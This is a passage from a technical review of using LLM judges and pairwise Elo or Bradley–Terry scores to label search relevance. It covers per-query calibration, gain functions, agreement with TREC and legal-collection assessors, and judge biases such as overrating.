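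Shrinking the scores for query 2 wouldn't solve this. nDCG divides by the ideal DCG for the same query, so multiplying every gain by 0.1 changes nothing. Adding a constant does change nDCG. If every score for query 1 were 5 points higher, Y's nDCG there would be 0.85 instead of 0.61. With linear gains, nDCG therefore depends on where each query's zero is, but not on the scale of its scores. To stop a query with no good documents from counting, an evaluator has to drop it, set all its gains to zero, or report DCG instead of nDCG.

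### What this does to a trained model

A pointwise reranker reads one query and one document at a time, so its score can't depend on how good the other candidates were. In the example, its training data would contain an irrelevant document labelled 5 and a related one labelled 0. If the model gives both the same score, the score with the lowest squared error is 2.5, which is wrong for both. ZeroEntropy's *Improving Retrieval with ELO Scores* (2025) describes this problem as the "least bad result" getting a very high rating. It also describes the reverse, where somewhat relevant documents get low ratings because the query has hundreds of relevant results.

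Training on differences between documents for the same query avoids the problem, because any constant added to that query's scores cancels out. According to *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), preferences between a query's documents are enough for many ranking algorithms, whereas a low absolute error on each document requires scores calibrated across queries. A model trained only on differences can order results, but an application can't use its scores to decide whether to show any result at all. *Poolwise* (2026) examines the related question of whether a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, can have its accuracy within one prompt used to predict the quality of answers selected across prompts.

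### Centring or rescaling each query

The simplest remedies use only the scores. Centring, which zELO uses, sets each query's average score to zero and so assumes that the average candidate is equally relevant for every query. Rescaling to a fixed range, as in SABER-Math, assumes that the best candidates are equally good across queries and the worst equally bad. Both assumptions are more plausible when every pool is large and contains some good documents and many poor ones, but they fail for query 2.

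Rescaling also depends on the two most extreme scores, which are the least reliable. In the earlier example, weaker regularisation raised the undefeated document's lead over the average from 529 to 921 Elo points. If the worst document is 500 points below average, this change alone lowers the score of a document 200 points above average from 3.4 to 2.5 on the 0-to-5 scale.

### Comparing documents for different queries

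ZeroEntropy's article describes a way to estimate an offset $b_q$ for each query. The judge sees two query-document pairs with different queries and decides in which pair the document is more relevant to its own query. With $e_j$ as the score of document $j$ within its query, the model is

$$P\big((q_i,d_j)\text{ beats }(q_a,d_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(b_i+e_j)-(b_a+e_b)]}}$$

As with ordinary comparisons, an ensemble of LLMs judged a sample and the company's distilled judge handled the remaining millions. The company then chose the offsets that best fit the verdicts.

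In the example, if E for query 1 beats A for query 2 in 73% of comparisons, their total scores must differ by 1 logit, so the offset for query 1 must be 5 logits higher than the offset for query 2. Offsets of +2.5 and −2.5 put the first query's documents between 4.5 and 0.5, and the second's between −0.5 and −4.5. Close matches are again the most informative, so the best pairs combine a weak document for an easy query with a strong one for a hard query. Comparing the two A documents would be less informative, because the first would win 99.3% of the time.

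The method assumes that a judge can make such comparisons consistently. ZeroEntropy calls these comparisons "apples-to-oranges", says they are much noisier than ordinary ones, and needed special prompts to get its LLMs to agree. The comparisons must also link all the queries, just as ordinary comparisons must link all the documents.

None of the three accounts compares rerankers trained with and without the offsets, so it is unclear how much the offsets helped. The zELO paper by Pipitone and colleagues describes only centring, although ZeroEntropy's summary of it, *Paper TLDR* (2025), lists cross-query calibration as one of the steps.

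An offset also doesn't change the scale of the scores, so a gap of one logit can still mean a large difference in relevance for one query and a small one for another. Schmidt and colleagues estimated a separate scale factor for each query in NanoBEIR, and the middle 90% of the factors ranged from 0.86 to 2.72.

### Asking the same questions about every document

Schmidt and colleagues estimate both the offset and the scale factor without comparing queries. Their judge answers five yes/no questions about each document: whether it is on topic, contains useful information, discusses the particular thing asked about, answers the query directly, and treats the topic in depth. The chance that document $i$ passes question $c$ for query $j$ is

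$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_c(\tau_j s_i+\alpha_j-\beta_c)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the Bradley–Terry score, $\tau_j$ is the query's scale factor and $\alpha_j$ is its offset. A question's difficulty, $\beta_c$, and how sharply it separates documents, $\gamma_c$, are the same for all queries. The model comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to put students who took different tests on one scale. Fitting it means searching for the values that best explain the judge's answers, and doesn't change the order of documents within each query.

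On NanoBEIR, the on-topic question had a difficulty of −2.57 and the direct-answer question had a difficulty of 0.71. With a scale factor of 1 and the offsets from the example, C has a calibrated score of 2.5 for query 1 and −2.5 for query 2. Under the model, C has an 89% chance of passing the direct-answer question for query 1 and a 2% chance for query 2. It still has about a 50% chance of passing the on-topic question for query 2.

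Calibration made the scores much more comparable between queries. The rank correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. For individual documents pooled over all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69, depending on the collection, to 0.75–0.83. The test somewhat favours the method because the annotators answered questions deliberately written to resemble the rubric.

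The method assumes that the judge applies the questions equally strictly to every query. It uses no human labels, so a judge that is too lenient on every query would produce scores that are comparable but too high. In the full procedure, the rubric takes 100 calls per query in addition to the 136 for the ranking, with ten documents in each call.

If the rubric supplies the common scale, an evaluator might skip the comparisons. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by using the share of rubric questions a document passed as its gain. On NanoBEIR, this separated 60.7% of pairs of rerankers at the 5% significance level, close to the 63.5% for the full method and far above the 34.1% for the original labels. The comparisons mainly helped order documents with the same rubric answers. Three LLM judges from other model families preferred the full method's top ten to the rubric's in at least 80.6% of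 the queries where they had a preference. Those judges may share the first judge's preferences, so the case for adding comparisons to a good rubric is fairly weak for the purpose of ranking systems.

### Anchors with known human grades

An anchor is a document with a known human grade that is included in the comparisons. Two anchors per query can fix both the zero point and the units of the scores. Suppose an assessor gives B a 3 and E a 1 for query 1. Their scores are 3 logits apart, so each logit is worth two thirds of a grade, which puts C at 2.3 and D at 1.7. The assessor would give both a 2. For query 2, the assessor gives both B and E a 0, so every document gets a 0.

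At the 25 cents per judgement that Faggioli and colleagues cite, two anchors for each of 1,000 queries would cost $500. One unusual grade can affect the whole query. If the assessor had given E a 0 for query 1, D would have dropped from 1.7 to 1. The method also assumes that, between the anchors, equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in grade.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of visual taste, provides some evidence that anchors stabilise the scale. It combined experts' comparisons and ratings into scores from 1 to 5. Anchored Elo and anchored Bradley–Terry scores differed by only 0.16 points on average. The unanchored versions had a similar order but average differences of 0.34 to 0.52 points. This agreement between methods doesn't show that the anchored scores were closer to fresh human grades.

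A search document's relevance depends on the query, so the same document can't be an anchor for every query the way a picture can. Either the anchor would have to be a fixed query-document pair, which brings back the difficult comparisons across queries, or each query would need its own anchors.

### A pointwise check of the top document

The evaluator can do less grading by checking only the top document for each query. If that document is irrelevant, the evaluator can set all the gains for that query to zero. This takes one extra LLM call or human judgement per query, and would correctly remove query 2 from the example. It assumes that the comparisons put the best document first.

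An LLM may grade too generously for this job. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a comparison on three years of TREC data in which an LLM graded 3,063 passages as perfectly relevant, while people gave that grade to 2,429. A lenient judge will let through some queries that have no good documents, so it is worth having a person check the borderline cases.

Grading the winner doesn't show where in the list documents stop being relevant. If the order is reliable, a binary search can find that point. The evaluator grades the middle document, moves to the lower-ranked half if it is relevant or the higher-ranked half if it isn't, and repeats. For 100 documents, this takes about seven grades.

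Another option is to grade every document and use the comparisons only to correct the order. Schmidt and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Le Yan and colleagues that changes the pointwise grades as little as possible until they agree with the pairwise order. If A is graded 2 and B is graded 3, but A wins the pairwise comparison, the adjustment with the smallest total squared change gives both 2.5. The common scale still comes entirely from the pointwise judge, so it includes that judge's mistakes.

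### Mapping scores to human grades

With a sample of human labels, an evaluator can learn which scores correspond to which grades. An ordinal model estimates a cut-off $c_k$ for each grade:

$$P(\text{grade}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as-c_k)}}$$

With $a=1$ and cut-offs of −1, 0.5 and 2, a document with a score of 1 has an 88% chance of a grade of at least 1, a 62% chance of at least 2 and a 27% chance of a 3. Its expected grade is the sum of these probabilities, 1.77. A monotone mapping is more flexible because it requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower grade, but it needs more labels to avoid fitting noise.

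*Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation* (Mercer), an R package for scoring student writing, offers both kinds of mapping. It can also assign performance levels so that their frequencies match a chosen distribution. For search, matching the same distribution within every query would repeat the original mistake, because query 2 would get the same share of top grades as every other query.

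A single mapping fitted to the pooled scores can correct the spacing between grades, but it assumes that every query has the same zero point. In the example, a score of +2 corresponds to a human grade of 3 for one query and 0 for the other, so a mapping fitted to both would predict about 1.5 for both. The evaluator should estimate the offsets first, or fit a separate offset for each query from that query's own labels as part of the mapping.

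### Gain functions and cut-offs

To compute nDCG from comparable scores, the evaluator must still choose how much gain each score earns. A document scored 4 has twice the gain of one scored 2 if gains are linear, and five times the gain if they are $2^G-1$, where $G$ is the score. The pairwise comparisons provide no evidence for either ratio.

The choice can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose six documents have comparable scores of 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0. System X returns the documents scored 5, 1 and 0, and system Y returns those scored 4, 3 and 3.

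| Gain | nDCG@3, X | nDCG@3, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| $2^G-1$ | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 1 if the score is at least 3, otherwise 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 if the score is at least 4, otherwise 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 if the score is 5, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Linear gains on rescaled scores also give a lot of credit for mediocre results. If 150 candidates have scores spread evenly from 0 to 5, a system that returns them in random order has an average nDCG@10 of about 0.51. The average falls to 0.28 with gains of $2^G-1$, and to 0.20 with a yes/no cut-off that counts only scores of 4 or more as relevant. A yes/no cut-off hides differences between documents, however, because it gives equal gains to at least about half of all pairs among the 150 documents.

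Schmidt and colleagues calculate a document's gain as a weighted average of its calibrated chances of passing each question, with more weight on the questions that separate documents most sharply. On NanoBEIR, the gain is 0.22 for a document with an even chance of being on topic and 0.69 for one with an even chance of answering directly. About 79% of the candidates have gains below 0.22. The gains never reach zero, so a query with no good documents would still count in full unless the evaluator dropped it. This hardly affected their tests, because each benchmark query has at least one document labelled relevant.

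Before publishing a ranking of systems, an evaluator should calculate it with several reasonable gain functions and cut-offs. If two systems change places, the comparisons alone can't establish which is better.

### Compatibility, a measure that uses only the order

*Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) uses a measure called compatibility, which needs no gains. It compares a system's list with an ideal ranking that leaves out irrelevant documents. If documents tie in the ideal ranking, the measure uses whichever order of them is closest to the system's list.

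The similarity between a system's ranking $R$ and an ideal ranking $I$ is their rank-biased overlap. If the first $k$ places of the two rankings have $m_k$ documents in common, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{RBO}(R,I)=(1-p)\left(m_1+\frac{m_2}{2}\,p+\frac{m_3}{3}\,p^2+\cdots\right)$$

Each term contains the share of documents the two rankings have in common down to that rank. The parameter $p$ sets how much weight the lower ranks get. Clarke and colleagues found that $p = 0.80$ corresponds roughly to nDCG@3 and 0.90 to nDCG@10. When the ideal ranking is short, they divide by $\mathrm{RBO}(I,I)$ so that a perfect list scores 1.

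Suppose the ideal ranking is A, B, C and $p$ is 0.80. A system that returns A, C, B has the same first document as the ideal ranking, one of the same top two, and all of the same top three, which gives a compatibility of 0.89. A system that returns an irrelevant document followed by A, B, C scores 0.56. If B and C had the same relevance level, the first system would score 1. Raising A's score from 5 to 50 would not change any of these results.

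Compatibility therefore needs no gain function and doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores, but it still requires choosing a zero. If all five documents for query 2 enter the ideal ranking, a system gets full credit for putting irrelevant documents in the right order. Someone has to decide which documents to leave out, because pairwise comparisons can't determine this.

Clarke and colleagues started with 29,350 human-graded passages from a TREC track on conversational questions, then had crowd workers compare the best ones for each question to find the top five. Their ideal ranking put those five first, followed by the other relevant passages in order of grade. Grades alone could not identify the best answers to one question about foods high in iron, because 55 passages had the top grade.

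The finer order changed the conclusions. One system built on the neural language model BERT scored 15% higher than a traditional system on nDCG@3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). On compatibility, it scored 97% higher (p < 0.000001). The improvement came from the preferences rather than the formula. With grades alone, compatibility separated 71.0% of system pairs, about the same as nDCG@3 (71.7%). Adding the preferences raised compatibility's share to 76.5%.

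When the ideal ranking comes from win counts and each document has eight comparisons, only nine win counts are possible, so many of 100 documents will tie. Compatibility breaks each of these ties in the system's favour. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that how ties are handled can change the overlap substantially. Bradley–Terry scores produce fewer ties, but many of the distinctions they add will be smaller than their margin of error.

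## How closely the scores match human labels

Researchers test LLM labels against human labels in two ways. They check whether the LLM puts two documents for the same query in the same order as a person does, or they rank search systems using each set of labels and compare the two rankings. A labelling method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

A labeller that makes fewer mistakes can still rank two systems wrongly if its mistakes favour one of them. Suppose that, over 50 queries, system X returns six relevant documents in every ten and system Y returns five. One labeller gets 20% of the labels wrong at random, whether the document is relevant or not. X then appears to have 5.6 relevant documents per query and Y 5.0, and the labeller ranks X first about 99% of the time. A second labeller gets only 10% of the labels wrong, but every mistake is to mark an irrelevant document from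 Y as relevant. Y then appears to have seven relevant documents per query, so this labeller ranks Y above X.

### Five ways to label the same passages

Arabzadeh and Clarke ran both tests on five kinds of label, all from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They used passages from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 TREC deep learning tracks, and answers to 200 open-ended questions from ANTIQUE, a collection based on Yahoo Answers. The methods were:

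- yes/no labels, using the prompt from Faggioli and colleagues
- grades from 0 to 3 from UMBRELA, an open-source copy of the labelling method that Microsoft developed for Bing
- Exam, in which the model writes ten questions based on the query alone, then checks how well each passage answers them
- AutoNuggetizer, in which the model collects facts from passages already judged relevant, keeps up to 20 of them, and checks which ones each passage supports
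- pairwise preferences.

For the preferences, GPT-4o compared each pair of documents in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two answers contradicted each other. Clarke's 2021 sampling scheme kept the total below seven pairs per document, and each document's score was its number of wins.

To test how well the LLM's scores ordered passages, Arabzadeh and Clarke sorted each query's passages into three groups by human grade: best (the highest grade given for that query), acceptable (anything between that and 0) and unacceptable (0). They then took pairs from different groups and counted how often the LLM gave the better passage a higher score. Equal scores did not count as agreement.

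Preferences matched the human order most often. Averaged over the four collections, they matched it on 91% of pairs with one best and one unacceptable passage, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for AutoNuggetizer. On pairs with one best and one acceptable passage, they matched it on 71%, also the highest figure.

Part of this lead comes from counting ties as failures, because win counts can take many values and UMBRELA has only four grades. On the harder pairs, which compare a best passage with an acceptable one, yes/no labels tied 77% of the time, so they could not have matched on more than 23%. But ties don't explain the whole lead. If all of UMBRELA's failures on the easier pairs had been ties, and each had earned half credit, its score would have been 89.5%, still below the 91% for preferences. Half credit for ties would give yes/no labels at most 61.5% on the harder pairs.

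The human order in this test comes from grades that assessors gave to passages one at a time. People did not compare the passages directly, which Arabzadeh and Clarke leave to future work.

### Why the system rankings were worse

For the second test, Arabzadeh and Clarke ranked the runs submitted to TREC by compatibility, the measure that uses only the order of the documents. They compared each ranking with the official one, which uses human grades and nDCG@10. They left out ANTIQUE because it had too few runs. The table gives Kendall's τ, with one version each of Exam and AutoNuggetizer.

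| Labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| UMBRELA | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Yes/no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Exam (highest-scoring question) | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Pairwise preferences | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| AutoNuggetizer (all facts) | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |

The first row shows how much the ranking changes when only the measure changes. Preferences matched the human labels almost as well as UMBRELA in 2019, with a gap of about three pairs of systems, but did worse than UMBRELA in the other two years. The 59 runs in 2020 form 1,711 pairs. UMBRELA put about 91 of these in the opposite order from the human labels, and preferences about 127. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

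Arabzadeh and Clarke recommend using preferences to match human labels and UMBRELA or yes/no labels to rank systems. Several features of the experiment could have produced this pattern even if GPT-4o's preferences were good.

Only the first test penalised ties. A labeller that can't separate a best passage from an acceptable one gives them equal credit, which blurs the differences between systems without favouring any of them. This probably explains how yes/no labels could tie on most of the harder pairs and still produce the best system ranking in two of the three years.

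Comparison with the official ranking also favours labels that resemble grades, as Arabzadeh and Clarke acknowledge. In 2019 and 2020, the average query had about 14 passages with the top human grade, and in 2021 it had 19. A system that returned any ten of these would get a perfect nDCG@10. Preferences also rank the passages within that group, so a system's score depends on which ones it returns. If those finer distinctions are correct, preferences match the official ranking less closely because they contain more information than the grades behind it. The gap between UMBRELA and preferences was widest in 2021, which fits this explanation, but three years are too few to establish a trend.

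If the finer distinctions are wrong, sparse sampling may be the cause. With fewer than seven pairs per document, a document took part in fewer than 14 comparisons on average. That is usually enough to separate a very good passage from an irrelevant one, which is most of what the first test requires, but not to order the best passages reliably. Errors in that order matter because compatibility gives the most weight to the top of the list.

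Counting wins and ignoring ties adds another error. Suppose passage A wins five comparisons and ties five, while B wins six and loses four. If ties count as half a win, A leads by 7.5 to 6. If they count as zero, B leads by 6 to 5. Good passages that face other good passages will have more ties, so ignoring ties can lower the scores of the passages that matter most. Win counts also ignore how strong the opponents were.

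Finally, compatibility leaves irrelevant passages out of its ideal ranking. Human and UMBRELA grades show which passages are irrelevant, but win counts don't. Presumably only passages with no wins were left out, so an irrelevant passage that beat another irrelevant passage would have stayed in. This would mainly affect queries with few good passages.

The study tests one sparse schedule with a crude way of adding up the results, so it isn't a direct test of Elo or Bradley–Terry scores. Arabzadeh and Clarke have published their judgements, so other researchers could fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same preferences, count ties as half-wins and recalculate the system rankings without paying for new LLM calls.

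### Tests of fitted scores against people

The direct evidence on fitted scores, such as SABER-Math's 78% agreement with human choices and the correlations reported by Schmidt and colleagues, is mostly about documents. It doesn't show whether the scores would rank search systems in the same order as human labels would.

Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel (2024), in *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo*, used RAGElo, a toolkit that compares question-answering systems by Elo rating, to test six versions of an assistant that answers questions about products from the chipmaker Infineon. Three versions used RAG-Fusion, which rewrites the user's question in several ways and merges the search results, and the other three searched only for the original question. GPT-4o compared the versions' answers on 200 questions written by LLMs, and the team averaged the Elo ratings over 500 tournaments. RAG-Fusion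 with keyword search came first with 571 points, and embedding search without RAG-Fusion came last with 436.

The team reports a Kendall's τ of about 0.56 and a Spearman's ρ of about 0.59 between the LLM and Infineon's experts. These figures come from a separate exercise in which the LLM and the experts rated individual answers for relevance, accuracy, completeness and precision, so they don't measure whether the Elo ratings agree with the experts. The paper compares its τ with values of 0.76 and 0.86 from Faggioli and colleagues, but the 0.86 measures agreement on how search systems rank, where errors on single items can average out.

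The experts' ratings only partly support the Elo result. The experts rated RAG-Fusion's answers significantly more complete (p ≈ 0.01) but significantly less precise (p ≈ 0.04), meaning less likely to stick to the product in question. GPT-4o was instructed to value depth and level of detail when comparing answers, which probably helped RAG-Fusion. Rackauckas and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently call RAG-Fusion's answers better in general.

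### Overrating

LLM judges tend to grade more generously than people. Yu and colleagues measured this in February 2026 with their four small open models. On passages from the 2019 TREC track, the models graded 47% to 62% of passages higher than NIST's assessors had, and 8% to 12% lower. With yes/no labels, they were too generous on 19% to 38% of passages and too strict on 4% to 11%. Agreement with the assessors (κ) was 0.25 to 0.42 on yes/no labels and 0.11 to 0.22 on the four grades.

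The models often gave irrelevant passages a middle grade but rarely the top one, which made it harder to distinguish irrelevant passages from partly relevant ones. If a judge raised every grade by the same amount, pairwise comparison would remove the error because the order of the documents wouldn't change, but the models' errors weren't that uniform.

The pairwise part of the study gave the models up to 60 pairs per query, drawn equally from the three kinds that Arabzadeh and Clarke used. The models had to choose a winner each time, and each pair was presented in both orders. The table shows the results for the 2019 passages. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives half credit when a model chose different winners in the two orders.

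| Judge | Released | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Wrong in both orders | Right, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | April 2025 | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | September 2024 | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 73.6% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the models were 85% to 93% accurate when they gave the same verdict in both orders, with Qwen the most accurate. But leaving out contradictions removes many of the hard pairs, and Qwen contradicted itself most often. With half credit, the four models are almost equal. (The lowest published rate of contradictions, 24% for Llama on the 2020 passages, is probably a misprint for 30%, since the three shares otherwise add up to only 94%.)

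Yu and colleagues interpret contradictions as a form of overrating, because the judge treats a poor passage as equal to a good one. The judge could equally be underrating the good passage. A comparison doesn't measure how relevant either passage is on its own, so it can't distinguish overrating from underrating.

A contradiction rate this high matters less when a program combines many verdicts into one score. But all four models gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a third of the pairs of a best and an unacceptable passage, where the difference should be obvious. Arabzadeh and Clarke's 91% on such pairs came from a much stronger model and combined verdicts, so a small judge is unlikely to match it.

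### UMBRELA at TREC

The strongest early evidence for LLM grades came from the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft had been using LLM labels at Bing since late 2022, but its published test used an old TREC collection whose human labels the model might have seen in training. The 2024 track used 301 new queries, collected shortly before the submission deadline. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's GPT-4o grades with those of NIST's assessors on 27 of these queries, for 77 runs from 19 teams.

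| Measure | τ, systems ranked by average score | τ, systems ranked on each query, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in a system's first 100 results. Correlations were about as high on the new queries as on the older collections, so they are unlikely to come mainly from memorised labels.

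The agreement in the first column depends on averaging over queries, as the second column shows. On a single query, nDCG@20 scores from UMBRELA's labels ordered the systems quite differently from scores based on the assessors' labels. When scores were averaged over random samples of nine queries, τ was 0.77, and with 18 queries it was 0.81. LLM labels are therefore a poor basis for deciding which system handles a particular query best, even when the overall ranking is sound.

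NIST's assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, grading about 52% of the pool as irrelevant compared with about 33%. Of the passages that UMBRELA graded 3, the assessors graded 263 as 3 and 384 as 2. Some disagreements came from inferences that the assessor didn't make. For a query about the Roman general Marius, one passage described him accurately in a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA graded it perfectly relevant, and the assessor graded it irrelevant.

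The track also tested whether people and the LLM could share the labelling. On other queries, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected, with or without its grades shown. This cut the number of passages to read by about 40%, but the resulting system rankings were no closer to UMBRELA's or to the fully manual one. The team concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual labels for ranking runs. But it had no second set of human grades for the same queries, so it couldn't compare the disagreement between UMBRELA and a person with the disagreement between two people.

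### Which measures survive

Most studies of LLM labels report nDCG, but Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, tested four measures on a Brazilian collection of 14,469 legal documents. Four auditors from the court that issued the documents graded 812 query-document pairs for 46 queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant, and the team averaged their grades. Three LLMs graded the same pairs, both with and without writing a reason first. The team then ranked 15 search systems.

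Besides nDCG@10, the measures were precision, recall and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Precision is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in those ten. MRR is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. The table gives the range of τ across both prompts.

| Judge | Released | nDCG@10 | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
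|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.81–0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | January 2026 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.94 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.77–0.84 |

The team concludes that LLM labels are suitable for nDCG@10 and MRR but not for precision or recall. Generous grading is a plausible cause. Precision and recall treat each document as either relevant or not, so a judge that accepts too many documents changes them directly. With about 6.5 relevant documents per query, one extra document can change recall a lot.

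The evidence against precision is weaker than it looks. When the team ranked the systems with one auditor's grades at a time, the τ values for precision were 0.67, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.90. The LLMs therefore did about as well as a typical auditor. The systems' precision scores ranged only from 0.137 to 0.191, so their order is unstable whoever supplies the labels.

The agreement on nDCG@10 is also less certain than it appears in the table. With only 15 systems, each pair ranked in the opposite order from the human labels lowers τ by about 0.02, and eight of the systems were variants of BM25. When the team resampled the queries, most of the LLMs' intervals for τ extended below 0.9.

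Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that LLM labels may be more stable than those of a single human annotator. For nDCG@10, two auditors reached 0.92 and 0.94, but the other two reached only 0.54. Those two had left 87 and 99 pairs ungraded, which probably explains much of the difference. The comparison also favours the auditors, because each auditor's grades are included in the reference average.

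The judge whose document scores were closest to the auditors' was again not the best at ranking systems. DeepSeek had the smallest average error, at 0.46 to 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for the others. Yet it was clearly the worst on MRR and had the lowest single τ for nDCG@10. κ was 0.32 to 0.53 between an LLM and an auditor, 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors, and 0.63 to 0.91 between LLMs. The LLMs therefore differ from the auditors in some of the same ways, and averaging several LLMs would not remove those differences. These κ values penalise large disagreements more than small ones, so they run higher than the unweighted values from TREC.

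MRR can also be unreliable. *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, to grade passages from the 2023 TREC track with a detailed rubric. The resulting system rankings had a Spearman's ρ of 0.96 with the human ones on nDCG@10, but only 0.34 on MRR. With the yes/no prompt from Faggioli and colleagues, the same model reached 0.99 on nDCG@10 and 0.96 on MRR. MRR uses only the judge's division of passages into relevant and irrelevant, and the prompt can change that division.

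Elo and Bradley–Terry scores don't divide documents into relevant and irrelevant until someone chooses a cut-off. Precision, recall and MRR computed from them therefore depend on that cut-off as well as on the scores.

### Newer judges

Newer models still disagree with human assessors about individual documents. The 2025 TREC track replaced short queries with requests of several sentences, and NIST's assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request they covered. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* by Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) reports that the best set of LLM labels, from GPT-OSS-120B (released in August 2025), matched the assessors' exact grade on 34% of passages (κ = 0.21). GPT-5, released the same month, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched on 29% (κ = 0.10 and 0.15, respectively). More reasoning didn't reliably help,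 since GPT-OSS-120B did worse at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one.

An ensemble of LLMs ranked the 46 submitted runs much as the assessors did, and the same two runs came first and second on nDCG@30 in both rankings. The order just below them was less stable. One run fell from fourth under human labels to eighth under LLM labels, and another rose from ninth to fifth. The two runs' scores under human labels differed by only 0.013 and came from 22 queries, so neither order is certain.

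The most recent replication, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026), used Jev, the inexpensive judge that returns probabilities instead of text. In October 2026, version 1.13 graded the 812 legal pairs and matched the auditors' average grade on 54.8% of them. A judge that called every document irrelevant would have matched on 63% but been useless for ranking systems. Jev's ranking of the 15 systems agreed with the ranking from human labels at a τ of 0.92 on nDCG@10 and 0.90 on MRR. On a larger collection, with 8,205 expert labels on Brazilian legislative proposals, Jev matched 64.9% of the grades, and its τ was again between 0.90 and 0.93.

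Across these studies, the correlations for nDCG have changed little since the first LLM labels.

| Judge | Released | Study | Collection | τ on nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Faggioli and colleagues | TREC 2021 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Upadhyay and colleagues | TREC 2024 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Dewan and colleagues | TREC 2023 | 0.85–0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | Fernandes and colleagues | NormasTCU | 0.90–0.92 |
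| Sabiazinho-4 | January 2026 | Fernandes and colleagues | NormasTCU | 0.87–0.92 |
| Jev 1.13 | 2026 | Fernandes and Pereira | NormasTCU | 0.92 |

All of these judges graded one document at a time, so the table doesn't show whether pairwise scores from a 2026 model would do better. The collections and systems also differ too much for the small differences in τ to measure progress. Different groups of human assessors reach a τ of about 0.88 to 0.94 with each other, so a better judge has little room to score higher on this test.

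## Judge biases that more comparisons do not remove

An LLM judge can agree with people about most documents and still favour some kinds of text for reasons unrelated to relevance. If it does this in every comparison, the bias becomes part of the scores, and more comparisons make the scores more precise without removing the bias.

### How a constant bonus gets into the scores

Suppose document A is 100 Elo points more relevant than document B, but B repeats the query word for word, and the judge treats that as worth 200 points. The judge then picks B 64% of the time, as if B were 100 points better. In general, let $r_i$ be the relevance of document $i$ and $b$ the bonus, both in logits, and let $x_i$ be 1 for documents with the feature and 0 for the rest. Then

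$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_i+bx_i)-(r_j+bx_j)]}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r_i+bx_i$ in place of $s_i$, so the fitted scores converge to relevance plus the bonus. By the earlier standard-error formula, B's 100-point lead has a 95% margin of ±340 after 8 comparisons per document, so A, the more relevant document, still comes first by chance 28% of the time. After 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin is ±30 and A comes first less than 0.1% of the time.

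Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved the same result for a Thurstone-type model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. Two documents are ranked in the wrong order whenever the less relevant one has the feature and the gap in relevance is smaller than the bonus.

The checks from earlier sections would miss this error. A judge that adds a bonus to relevance still ranks candidates on a single scale, so it would produce few cycles, the model would predict held-out pairs well, and scores from two halves of the comparisons would agree. If every candidate has the feature, the bonus cancels out and does no harm.

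### Repeating the words of the query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs grade passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC deep learning tracks. They noticed that many of the passages that LLMs accepted and people rejected contained the query's words but did not answer the query. On average, 80% of the query's words appeared in the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted, compared with 69% in those it correctly rejected.

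A direct test used nonsense passages of 100 random words with the query inserted at a random point. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. The other two prompts made this error less common, and GPT-4o largely avoided it. The models overrated real passages on the wrong topic more often than nonsense, though GPT-4 mostly raised their grades only to 1.

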